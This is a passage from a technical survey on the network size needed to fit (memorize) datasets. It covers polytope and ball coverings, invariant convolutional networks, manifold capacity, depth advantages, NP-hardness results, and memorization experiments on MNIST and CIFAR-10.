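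They also prove that topology alone, meaning the number of connected parts and holes in a region, can't determine the network size needed. A triangle and a 100-sided polygon both have one part and no holes. But if the other class fills everything outside a thin enough margin around the shape, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 3 neurons for the triangle and at least 50 for the polygon. Fitting a finite sample from these regions may take fewer.

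The number of faces can overstate the network size needed even for a single polytope. A regular hexagon has six faces, but three ReLU neurons are enough. The neurons have no bias, and their weight vectors point 120° apart, so each neuron switches between off and on at one of the hexagon's long diagonals. The sum of their outputs is constant on the hexagon's boundary, smaller inside and larger outside. Lee and colleagues prove that three is the minimum for one hidden layer.

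The theorem gives explicit weights for a known cover, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. To find a cover, Lee and colleagues train a network of the form above by gradient descent and compress it at intervals. The compression removes a neuron that has little effect on the boundary and scales up the weights of others until each polytope has sharp faces. They prove that a cover can be read off the network after enough repetitions of this step, but leave open whether it is the smallest one. They also ran the method on image datasets.

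### Counting shifted copies once

Ball coverings also waste neurons when the data contain the same picture in many positions, because each position may need its own ball. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen and colleagues change the distance so that it ignores shifts. For two images $x$ and $y$ of height $H$ and width $W$, they define

$$d(x,y)=\min_s\|x-T_s\,y\|,$$

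where $T_s$ runs over all $HW$ shifts, and pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other. A ball in this distance contains every image that is close to some shifted copy of its center. A translation-invariant mutual covering is a mutual covering made of such balls.

Their theorem has the same form as the one for ordinary networks. Suppose the images have $L$ color channels and lie within distance $R$ of the origin, and let $\lambda$ be at least of order $R$. Suppose too that, in the new distance, centers of opposite classes are at least $\delta$ apart and the radii meet the earlier condition with $\lambda$ in place of $R$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, a randomized algorithm then produces a shift-invariant convolutional network of threshold neurons that fits the data. The network has

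$$K=O\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\delta}\log\frac{2M^+M^-HW}{\eta}+\lambda\,\omega\right)$$

filters in its first layer, at most $M^+$ filters in its second, and $O\big((L+M^+)HWK\big)$ parameters. Here $M^+$ and $M^-$ count the new balls, and $\omega$ is the earlier mean-width term, computed for the part of a ball around a single shifted copy of its center.

A filter is a neuron that the network applies with the same weights at every position of the image. The first layer has random filters. The algorithm builds each second-layer filter around a plus image, as it builds neurons in the ordinary version. The network then takes the largest output of each second-layer filter over all positions. Shifting the input only moves these outputs, so the maximum stays the same.

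The new count can be $HW$ times smaller, but this doesn't reduce the bound on the number of parameters. Suppose a dataset contains every image in all $HW$ positions. An ordinary covering can then use $HW$ balls for each ball of the invariant covering. The ordinary theorem gives a parameter count of order $(d+M^+HW)$ times the width of the first layer, with $d=LHW$. The new theorem gives the same expression up to logarithms, because each second-layer filter has $HWK$ weights. The advantage of the invariant network is that it classifies all shifted copies correctly even if the dataset contains only one of them.

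The theorem extends to any finite group of rotations, reflections and similar transformations. In a test with points in the plane whose classes stay the same after a half turn, Dirksen and colleagues added the rotated copy of every point. The ordinary method then needed 2.07 times as many second-layer neurons as the invariant method needed filters, compared with 1.61 times without the added copies.

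Invariance can also make a dataset harder to fit. The new distance is never larger than the ordinary one, so it can bring the classes closer together and require smaller balls. For example, if the group includes 180-degree rotations, a handwritten 6 may be very close to a 9.

### One size for a whole distribution

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, define the number of parameters needed to fit data from a probability distribution, instead of a single dataset. The distribution $\mathcal D$ is over labeled points in the $n$-dimensional unit cube, with the two classes at least a distance $c$ apart. They prove that there is a number $N_{\mathcal D}$ such that, for every sample size, a ReLU network with at most $N_{\mathcal D}$ parameters can fit a random sample from $\mathcal D$ with probability 1. They call the smallest such number the memorization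 parameter complexity of $\mathcal D$.

The proof selects a subset of the sample such that every sample point lies near a subset point with the same label. Because the classes are $c$ apart and the cube is bounded, the subset's size has a limit that doesn't depend on the sample size. A network that gives the right label throughout a neighborhood of each subset point then fits the entire sample. If a hyperplane separates two clusters in 784 dimensions, $N_{\mathcal D}$ is at most 787, since one hidden ReLU neuron with 785 parameters and an output neuron with two are enough.

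This size is linked to the number of samples needed to generalize, meaning to classify new points from $\mathcal D$ correctly. If a method always returns a fitting network with at most $N_{\mathcal D}$ parameters, about $N_{\mathcal D}^2$ samples are enough, up to logarithms and factors for the desired accuracy, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most roughly quadratic in its number of parameters. Conversely, Yu and colleagues prove that no fitting method can generalize on every distribution from many fewer than $N_{\mathcal D}^2$ samples.

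A network with on the order of $\sqrt N$ parameters, the size from the worst-case theorems, has no such guarantee. Yu and colleagues show that if the distribution has no sharp concentrations, some fitting network of about this size classifies at most 51% of new points correctly. They adapt the construction of Vardi and colleagues, choosing the network's outputs between the training points to be wrong as often as possible. This is consistent with the guarantee, because once $N$ exceeds $N_{\mathcal D}^2$, a network with $\sqrt N$ parameters has more than $N_{\mathcal D}$ parameters.

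A network with at most $N_{\mathcal D}$ parameters exists, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds one. Yu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, $S_{\mathcal D}$, which resembles a mutual covering number. Each point gets a ball whose radius is its distance to the other class divided by 3.1, and $S_{\mathcal D}$ is the smallest number of these balls that cover the distribution. With somewhat more than $S_{\mathcal D}$ samples, a polynomial-time algorithm produces a network that fits the data and generalizes. This network can have on the order of $N^2n$ parameters, or about 78 billion for $N = 10{,}000$ images of $n = 784$ pixels.

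Yu and colleagues' general upper bound on $S_{\mathcal D}$ is about $(6.2\,n/c)^n$. For $c=0.1$, this is roughly 15,000 in two dimensions and $10^{28}$ in ten. The bound can be far too high for a particular distribution, but they write that they don't know how to compute either $N_{\mathcal D}$ or $S_{\mathcal D}$.

### Manifold capacity

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) studies only a classifier's last step, the neuron that reads out the answer. The motivation comes from neuroscience. A dog seen from many angles and distances produces many patterns of activity in a group of neurons, and the set of all these patterns is the dog's manifold. A readout neuron that recognizes dogs has to put this whole set on one side of a hyperplane.

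Manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension of the space that a hyperplane through the origin can typically separate when each manifold gets a random label. For single points it is 2, as in Cover's theorem. If the manifolds have a finite dimension, the capacity is positive even when each contains infinitely many points.

The other extreme, where each manifold fills an entire flat $k$-dimensional subspace, has a simple solution. To keep such a subspace on one side, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all $k$ of its directions. With $n$ manifolds in $d$ dimensions, this uses up $nk$ dimensions. The remaining problem is to separate $n$ points in $d-nk$ dimensions, which is typically possible up to $n=2(d-nk)$. Solving for $n$ gives a capacity of

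$$\frac nd=\frac{2}{1+2k}.$$

For manifolds between these extremes, Chung and colleagues derive an effective radius $r$ and dimension $k$ from the points that determine the best hyperplane. This hyperplane depends on one "anchor point" from each manifold or its convex hull, and the anchor point moves when the other manifolds move. The radius is the typical distance of the anchor point from the manifold's center, in units of the center's distance from the origin. The dimension measures how widely the anchor point's direction varies. If the dimension is at least about 5, the capacity is approximately

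$$\alpha_c\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt k}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is Gardner's formula for random points that must keep a distance from the hyperplane. A manifold therefore acts like a single point with a safety margin. For small manifolds the margin $r\sqrt k$ is essentially the Gaussian mean width, which also appears in the bound from mutual coverings.

We can turn this into a width for the last hidden layer by asking how many neurons it needs before a hyperplane can separate 100 randomly labeled manifolds of dimension 25:

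| Radius | Manifolds per neuron | Neurons for 100 manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (points) | 2 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 104 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 1,350 |
| unlimited (whole subspaces) | 0.039 | 2,550 |

A manifold's effective dimension can be much lower than the number of directions in which it extends. Chung and colleagues consider an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. Its effective dimension is about 14 when the ellipsoid is small and approaches 200 only when the ellipsoid is very large.

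These formulas come from the non-rigorous method Gardner used and assume randomly oriented manifolds in a very large number of dimensions. They closely matched the paper's simulations. The theory predicts whether a separating hyperplane exists, and finding one is a convex problem for which Chung and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm. The theory doesn't cover the size of the layers that produce the manifolds.

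Researchers can also measure a version of the capacity directly for a trained network. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes this as finding the smallest number of dimensions in which the manifolds can still be separated after projection. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory to correlated manifolds and real-valued labels.

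### Twenty neurons for 1,025 alternating labels

All these sizes depend on the architecture. For the 1,025 points $i/1024$ on a line with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, …, one hidden layer of threshold neurons needs 1,024 neurons, while a deep ReLU network needs only 20.

The deep network uses Telgarsky's fold,

$$f(t)=2\sigma(t)-4\sigma\!\left(t-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. Only the first neuron is active up to $\tfrac12$ and both are active beyond it, so between 0 and 1 this is the mirror map, $2t$ and then $2(1-t)$. The result is again between 0 and 1, so the network can apply $f$ repeatedly.

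Applied to a data point, the first fold gives

$$f\!\left(\frac{i}{1024}\right)=\frac{i}{512}\ \text{ if } i\le512,\qquad f\!\left(\frac{i}{1024}\right)=\frac{1024-i}{512}\ \text{ if } i>512.$$

The denominator has halved, and the new numerator is even exactly when $i$ is even, because 1,024 is even. The second fold turns the denominator 512 into 256 and again doesn't change whether the numerator is even or odd. This continues through the tenth fold, which turns the denominator 2 into 1. The result is then a whole number, either 0 or 1, with the same parity as $i$, so it is 0 for even $i$ and 1 for odd $i$, which is the label.

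Each fold needs two neurons. The weighted sum that completes a fold can go straight into the two neurons of the next fold, and the output neuron computes the last sum. The network therefore has ten layers of two neurons and 61 parameters, compared with 3,073 for the threshold network. The earlier figure of at most 40 neurons came from Telgarsky's version, which passes each fold's result through another ReLU neuron so that the fold is 0 outside the interval. The data never leave the interval, so the extra neurons are unnecessary here.

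The saving comes from depth. With one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, the output along the line has at most $m+1$ straight pieces. Each piece crosses $\tfrac12$ at most once, and the labels require 1,024 crossings, so $m$ must be at least 1,023. In a deeper network, a layer of $m$ neurons can multiply the number of pieces by $m+1$, since each neuron can add one corner to every existing piece. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) similarly shows that composing a zigzag with $s$ peaks and one with $t$ peaks gives a zigzag with $2st$ peaks.

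Counting pieces also gives a lower bound on the network's size. Since $m+1\le2^m$, a ReLU network with $q$ hidden neurons, however they are arranged in layers, produces at most $2^q$ pieces. The network needs 1,024 pieces, so $q\ge10$, and the 20-neuron network has at most twice as many neurons as the smallest possible one.

| Method for the alternating labels | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|
| Ball-based algorithm | at least 1,536 |
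| Smallest polytope cover | 1,536 |
| One hidden layer of threshold neurons | 1,024 |
| Ten folds | 20 |
| Lower bound for any ReLU network | 10 |

Both data-dependent methods need more than the 1,024 neurons that are enough for every labeling. A polytope on a line is an interval with at most two ends, and every label change needs an end, so a cover has at least 1,024 faces and 512 polytopes. The algorithm of Dirksen and colleagues needs a first-layer neuron in each of the 1,024 gaps and 512 second-layer neurons. It would need many more in practice because it draws the first layer at random.

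A data-dependent bound is still an upper bound. It gives the size of one construction, which uses the kinds of structure its author had in mind, and a smaller network might fit the data by using some other structure. For this dataset, the two methods overstate the required size by a factor of at least 76.

Even the number of neurons is a debatable measure of a network's size. In *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) design activation functions with which $d+1$ hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube arbitrarily well. Any set of distinct labeled points can be fit by a continuous function, so 785 of these neurons could fit any number of distinct 784-pixel images with any two-class labels. By the counting argument, the weights would still have to hold about one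 bit per image to fit arbitrary labels.

Another possible measure is the size of the weights. Composing ten folds produces a zigzag with a slope of 1,024, because each fold doubles the slope. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the advantage of depth for such zigzags disappears if one measures a network's size by a norm of the weights instead of the number of neurons. For example, ten folds each scaled down to a quarter of their height compose to a single peak less than a thousandth high, instead of a zigzag.

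### Computing the smallest network

For threshold neurons on a line, finding the smallest network with one hidden layer only requires counting the label changes. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that for points in the plane, it is NP-hard to decide whether $k$ ReLU neurons in one hidden layer can fit a given set of real-valued labels. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find the smallest width, unless P = NP. They prove the same for threshold neurons with a linear output.

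The proof turns an NP-complete logic puzzle into a dataset. Each clause in the puzzle has three variables, and the task is to choose which variables are true so that every clause contains exactly one true variable. To fit the dataset, the network must build a straight ridge for every variable and every clause, using four ReLU neurons per ridge. A variable's ridge can run in two directions, one for "true" and one for "false". A clause's ridge can run in three, one for each variable that might be the true one.

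Extra points with label 1 link the choices. Each lies where a clause's ridge for one of its variables would cross that variable's "false" ridge. The network labels the point correctly only if exactly one of the two ridges passes through it, so the clause must select the variable if and only if the variable is true. A puzzle with three clauses and five variables becomes 279 points in the plane, which 32 neurons can fit if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

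The difficulty depends on both the width $k$ and the dimension $d$. Froese and Hertrich cite an algorithm with a running time of order $2^kN^{dk}$, apart from a factor for the length of the input. This is polynomial for fixed $k$ and $d$, but with four neurons and 784 dimensions the exponent is 3,136. They also prove, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, that the exponent of $N$ must grow in proportion to $d$ even for four neurons. A single ReLU neuron is an exception, since a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether it fits the data exactly. Another exception is a network that must compute a convex function, for which they give an algorithm that is polynomial for any fixed $k$ and $d$.

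Sangrock Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves a related result for functions instead of datasets. It is NP-hard to find the fewest neurons a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given function to within a given error, even for functions of one variable.

These theorems concern the hardest cases, and a particular dataset may be easy to fit. Froese and Hertrich's result also rules out efficient algorithms that always bring the training error of a $k$-neuron network within any fixed factor of the minimum, because when the minimum is zero, such an algorithm would have to reach zero too. It doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always fits the data with, say, twice as many neurons as necessary.

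## Building interpolating networks for given datasets

The mutual-covering bound has unstated constants, and finding the smallest network is NP-hard in general. One can instead find a sufficient size for a real dataset by running a construction on it and counting the neurons. Dirksen and colleagues ran their ball-based algorithm on artificial data and on images, and Lee and colleagues computed polytope covers of several image datasets. On handwritten digits, the polytope networks have fewer than 60 hidden neurons, while the ball-based ones have thousands.

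### Two half circles

Two Moons is a standard artificial dataset in the plane whose two classes form interlocking half circles that no line can separate. In their experiments, Dirksen and colleagues fixed the width of the random first layer and the bias range $\lambda$ in advance and recorded how often the finished network fitted every point. If the first layer fails to separate some pair of points, the neuron for a point may not activate even on that point. The algorithm then discards the neuron, and the network may misclassify some of the data.

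With 500 points per class and a data radius of 1, the success rate over 250 runs rose sharply from near zero to near one as the first layer widened. For $\lambda$ above 1, the width needed grew in proportion to $\lambda$, as the theorem predicts. The best $\lambda$ was somewhat below 1. With $\lambda=0$, every hyperplane passes through the origin, and no width worked because some points lie almost on the same ray. The smallest angle between two points was about 2.4 millionths of a radian, so the counting argument of Rajput and colleagues guarantees separation only with about 32 million neurons. Wherever nearly all runs succeeded, the second layer had far fewer neurons than there were points, and its width hardly changed.

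The theorem also predicts that the network stops growing as the number of points increases. To test this, Dirksen and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and drew increasingly large samples, with 100 runs per setting. The first-layer width needed for a reliable fit rose until the sample had about 800,000 points and then stayed constant. The second layer also stopped growing, so one network size was enough for all larger samples.

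That is a lot of points for two curves in the plane, but the required width depends on the closest pairs of points with opposite labels, and a growing sample keeps producing closer pairs long after it has densely covered the half circles. The data generator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to half circles that are 0.5 apart at their closest, so a few outlying points narrow the gap. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the classes have no fixed gap and the width should eventually increase again, though an overlap is very unlikely in samples of this size.

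### Two parallel lines

A second artificial dataset is a worst case for the method. The two classes lie on two parallel lines, and neighboring points on the same line are farther apart than the two lines. A single threshold neuron can separate the classes, but with 2,000 first-layer neurons and $\lambda=1$ the algorithm built one second-layer neuron for every point of the minus class.

Suppose the lines are 1 unit long and 0.01 apart, and each has a point every 0.02, with the points on one line directly opposite those on the other. A second-layer neuron outputs 1 roughly up to the distance of the nearest plus point, which is 0.01. The next minus point is 0.02 away, so the neuron covers only its own point, and the 51 minus points need 51 neurons.

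If the points are only 0.001 apart, each neuron covers up to 19 of them, and the algorithm needs between about 50 and 100 neurons no matter how many more points we add. The algorithm therefore stops needing one neuron per point once the points are closer together than the gap between the classes. This takes few points in the plane, but the two five-dimensional blocks need about 100 million balls, so the second layer could keep growing until the sample is very large.

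### Pairs of digits

MNIST contains 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Dirksen and colleagues took two digits at a time and increased the number of images, with 5,000 neurons in the first layer, $\lambda=0.5$ and 25 runs per setting. The size of the second layer leveled off for 1 against 9, but grew almost in proportion to the number of images for 1 against 8. For most other pairs, it did not level off completely either.

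They offer two explanations. MNIST may have too few images to show the leveling off, which is plausible because it has about 7,000 images per digit, while Two Moons needed about 400,000 points per class in only two dimensions. Alternatively, noise may make the classes overlap, such as when an 8 is written so narrowly that it looks like a 1. In that case, no fixed gap separates the classes, and the second layer would keep growing as images are added. Both explanations fit the observed curve for 1 against 8, and distinguishing between them would require many more images.

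### All ten classes

With ten classes, the ten one-against-the-rest networks share one random first layer, and the total width of the second layer is roughly the sum of ten covering numbers. Dirksen and colleagues applied this to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, each represented by 3,072 numbers.

On both datasets, hyperplanes through the origin ($\lambda=0$) needed the narrowest first layer. The smallest angle between two MNIST images is about 0.17 radians, or 10 degrees, so the counting argument guarantees separation with about 800 neurons instead of 32 million. The second layer, however, was smallest for $\lambda$ around 0.5 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. It kept shrinking as the first layer grew far wider than needed to fit the data, but even at its smallest it was large, especially on CIFAR-10.

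To see how the network uses these neurons, Dirksen and colleagues added a step in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* that removes the least important neurons one at a time, for as long as the network still fits a chosen fraction of the images. On MNIST, the number of neurons rises slowly with this fraction up to about 90%. Beyond that, each additional image requires its own neuron, so fitting only 95% of the images roughly halves the second layer. On CIFAR-10, this one-for-one growth starts at about 40%.

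This implies a minimum size for the second layers the method builds. Fitting the last 10% of MNIST takes at least one neuron for every ten images in the dataset, and fitting the last 60% of CIFAR-10 takes at least six for every ten. For 60,000 images, that is about 6,000 neurons for MNIST and 36,000 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the second layer stopped shrinking noticeably once the first had about 30,000 neurons. At that width, each second-layer neuron has 30,000 weights, so 6,000 neurons have 180 million.

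A network whose architecture doesn't depend on the data can be far smaller. A theorem by Yun and colleagues implies that two layers of 490 ReLU neurons, with about 626,000 parameters, can fit any 60,000 distinct images with any labels.

The ball-based networks are so large because each neuron's region ends at the nearest image of another class. If an image's nearest neighbor in pixel distance has a different label, the neuron built around that image covers no others. This probably happens often with photographs. Pixel distance depends heavily on background and brightness, so a photo of a dog on grass may be closer to a photo of a horse on grass than to one of a dog on snow.

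### Ignoring shifts

The convolutional version of the algorithm treats shifted copies of an image as the same image. If shifts are the structure that ordinary balls miss, this version should need a much smaller second layer. When Dirksen and colleagues compared the two versions with $\lambda=0$, the convolutional network needed fewer second-layer filters on MNIST than the ordinary network needed neurons, but slightly more on CIFAR-10. They suspect that ignoring shifts brought the CIFAR-10 classes closer together, which shrank the balls.

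Both versions also started to need a new neuron for each further image at about the same fraction of the images. This is probably because the subjects in both datasets are already centered, so there are few shifted copies to merge.

They then created shifted copies by placing every image in four horizontal positions, 7 pixels apart for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. On these datasets, the ordinary method needed 3.98 times as many second-layer neurons as the convolutional method needed filters for MNIST, and 3.92 times as many for CIFAR-10. This is almost the full factor of four, so the convolutional method exploits shifts when the data contain them. Shifts therefore do not explain why the original datasets need so many neurons or filters to fit.

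The convolutional networks had far fewer weights in the first layer:

| Dataset | First layer at which the second stopped shrinking much | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 30,000 neurons | 23.5 million |
| MNIST, convolutional | 60 filters | 47,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 40,000 neurons | 123 million |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 250 filters | 768,000 |

The convolutional networks still had more parameters in total. With 60 first-layer filters and 784 positions, each second-layer filter had about 47,000 weights, compared with 30,000 for a neuron in the ordinary network. Both kinds of network had the fewest parameters when the first layer was as narrow as possible, and even then the convolutional ones were larger. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where moving the filters two pixels at a time cut the number of positions from 1,024 to 256.

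### Small networks from polytopes

Lee and colleagues also separated each class from the other nine, using the training and compression procedure from the previous section. They looked for the smallest polytopes that correctly classify 99.99% of the training and test images combined. For each class, they covered either the class itself or the other nine, whichever took fewer faces. The datasets included Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 grayscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

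On MNIST, a polytope with four faces contains the zeros and almost nothing else, and one with only three faces contains all the other digits and almost no zeros. In Fashion-MNIST, trousers took the fewest faces, while shirts, coats and other tops took many more because they look alike. Some classes needed a second polytope to cut out images that the first wrongly included. Adding up the faces and polytopes of all ten classes gives the widths of the two hidden layers:

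| Dataset | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47 | 10 | 37,485 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 14 | 72,074 |
| CIFAR-10 | 178 | 12 | 549,272 |

The parameter counts are for fully connected layers, although most weights after the first layer are zero.

These networks don't quite interpolate. An accuracy of 99.99% on 70,000 images allows seven mistakes per class, or 70 over MNIST's ten classes. Adding a thin slab that contains only the misclassified image corrects each mistake and takes two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A network with at most 267 hidden neurons can therefore fit all of MNIST exactly. For CIFAR-10, with up to six mistakes per class, the same repair gives a network with at most 370 hidden neurons.

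The procedure lacks the guarantees of the ball-based algorithm. Dirksen and colleagues note that nothing is proved about its running time, the size of its networks or whether they fit the data. But when Lee and colleagues ran it twice on MNIST's images of the digit zero, starting from small weights, it produced two four-faced polytopes whose faces closely matched.

### No small covering, or missed structure?

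Dirksen and colleagues suggest that MNIST and CIFAR-10 may have no small mutual covering, and they doubt that balls are the right shape for images. Both appear to be true on MNIST. The width of the second layer indicates that the images need thousands of balls, but a few flat faces separate the same classes, so the method misses structure in the data.

A few faces are not enough to fit arbitrary labels, even in 784 dimensions. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane can split 70,000 points in 784 dimensions in at most about $2^{6{,}200}$ ways, so a polytope with four faces allows at most about $2^{24{,}800}$ labelings. There are about $2^{32{,}800}$ ways to choose a tenth of the images as the zeros, so such a polytope can fit fewer than one in $2^{7{,}900}$ of these choices. The real zeros are one of the choices it can fit, apart from a few mistakes. The same count rules out chance for up to five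 faces, which covers eight of the ten digits, but it is inconclusive for 8 and 9, which took eight and seven faces.

The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues take the small number of polytopes to mean that real datasets are geometrically simple. But each class has 6,000 images, and Baum's construction puts up to 3,072 of them in one slab, so two slabs, with four faces in total, are enough for *any* 6,000 images in general position. Lee and colleagues' polytopes have 7 to 29 faces per class. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Baum's slabs may have to be extremely thin, which requires very precise weights. Still, neither method has found simple structure in the raw pixels of CIFAR-10. The structure may not be there, or it may take a form that neither balls nor a few flat faces can capture.

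A successful run proves that a network of a certain size is large enough to fit the dataset. For MNIST, the smallest size proved sufficient has fallen from thousands of neurons with balls to 980 with the worst-case construction and at most 267 with repaired polytopes. Another method could lower it further.

A failed run proves even less about how large a network must be. When searching for the fewest parameters, Dirksen and colleagues stopped narrowing the first layer when the next step down failed in at least one of ten runs. Another random draw at that width might have worked, and so might weights chosen by another method. Proving that MNIST needs a network of a certain size would require ruling out every setting of the weights in every smaller network, which no number of runs can do.

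## What networks fit when trained by gradient descent

Nearly all networks in practical use are trained by gradient descent. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves all of them a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, and one pass through the dataset is called an epoch. Dirksen and colleagues point out that practitioners usually train networks with far more parameters than data points until the fit is nearly perfect. The smallest network that can be trained to such a fit depends on the data, the architecture and the training settings, and several groups have measured its size by varying one of these at a time.

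### Real images with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, first with the true labels and then with random ones, using the same architecture and training settings.

| Network | Parameters | Parameters per image | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
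|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, small version (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% | 100% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 100% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 24 | 100% | 99.34% |

Even the last network gets only 330 of the 50,000 images wrong. Random labels from ten classes carry about 166,000 bits for that many images, so these networks store roughly a tenth of a bit per parameter or slightly more. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to converge sooner on these than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to fit because they lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

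On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, using settings tuned for the true labels. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet no longer converged on random CIFAR-10 labels, but the other types of network still fitted them.

These experiments show that 24 to 35 parameters per image are about enough, but not how many are necessary. The simple construction with one neuron per point has $2N+d$ parameters. For CIFAR-10 with one output number per image, that is about 103,000 parameters, a twelfth as many as in the smallest network in the table.

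Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks fit real data and noise. They trained networks with two ReLU layers on MNIST, replaced some of the images with Gaussian noise, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 100%. With 50,000 examples, wider layers shortened training, but extra width stopped helping sooner on real images than on noise. They conclude that a smaller network is sufficient for real data. With 4,096 neurons per layer, adding examples lengthened training much more for noise than for real images.

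They also report that noisy MNIST data require a wider network, but this result concerns accuracy on held-out images. Their only evidence about fitting the training set comes from training times.

Another of their experiments suggests why real data are easier to fit. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. A network that stored its examples one by one would misclassify them all about equally often, so the network trained on real data probably relies on patterns that many examples share.

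### Where the interpolation threshold falls

As networks grow wider, their error on new data often peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which training first fits the whole dataset. This peak, part of the pattern called double descent, makes the threshold easy to spot.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden neurons. That is ten parameters per image, matching the ten classes. They used the squared loss, which reaches zero only if the network outputs exactly 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine on every image. The 4,000 images therefore impose 40,000 equations. For generic target values, a network with $P$ parameters can satisfy at most $P$ equations. Targets of 0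 and 1 are not generic, and the constructions with about $\sqrt N$ parameters exploit this, but the trained networks did not.

The count is exact when only the output neurons learn. In another experiment, Belkin and colleagues gave the hidden layer fixed random weights and trained on 10,000 examples from each of five datasets of images, speech and text. The threshold was at 10,000 hidden features every time. The output weights for each class must satisfy 10,000 linear equations, one per example, so random labels would have put the threshold in the same place. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) also places the threshold for the squared loss where the number of parameters equals the number of classes times the number of samples, though redundant data or parameters can move it. For example, if half of the images are copies of the other half, only half of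 the equations are distinct.

Belkin and colleagues estimate by this rule that ImageNet, with a million images and 1,000 classes, might require a billion parameters. A network can classify the images correctly with far fewer, because its output for the correct class only has to be the largest. Inception V3, which fitted 95.20% of the random ImageNet labels, has about 24 million parameters.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, studied larger image classifiers and translation models. They define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure $T$ on a data source $\mathcal D$ as

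$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\{\,n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of samples that it fits with an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$. The interpolation threshold is where the EMC equals the number of training samples. Unlike the VC dimension, the EMC depends on the true labels and the training procedure, so training for longer can raise it.

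Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. The threshold moved to wider networks when they added wrong labels, added training images, or randomly cropped and flipped the images during training. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), networks of the same type also needed more width to fit CIFAR-10 when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

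The earlier count of the bits in label mistakes gives a rough measure of how much more a network must fit when labels are noisy. For 50,000 images, specifying which labels are wrong and what the wrong labels are takes about 39,000 bits at 10% noise and 68,000 at 20%, compared with 166,000 for completely random labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.1$ without giving a principled reason. This tolerance is loose when the data are noisy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that learned the correct rule and none of the wrong labels would have a training error of exactly 10% and count as fitting the data.

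### Shrinking a network until training fails

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, started with a ReLU network large enough to fit random points on a sphere with random binary labels, then reduced its width until training failed. The number of parameters at which this happened grew in proportion to the number of points. After ten million steps, networks with about 8,000 parameters fit up to 2.8 points per parameter and failed above 2.9. With too few steps, training did not fit the larger datasets at any width.

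Varying the number of hidden layers from two to five made no visible difference. In the existence theorems, by contrast, depth reduces the required number of parameters from about $N$ to about $\sqrt N$.

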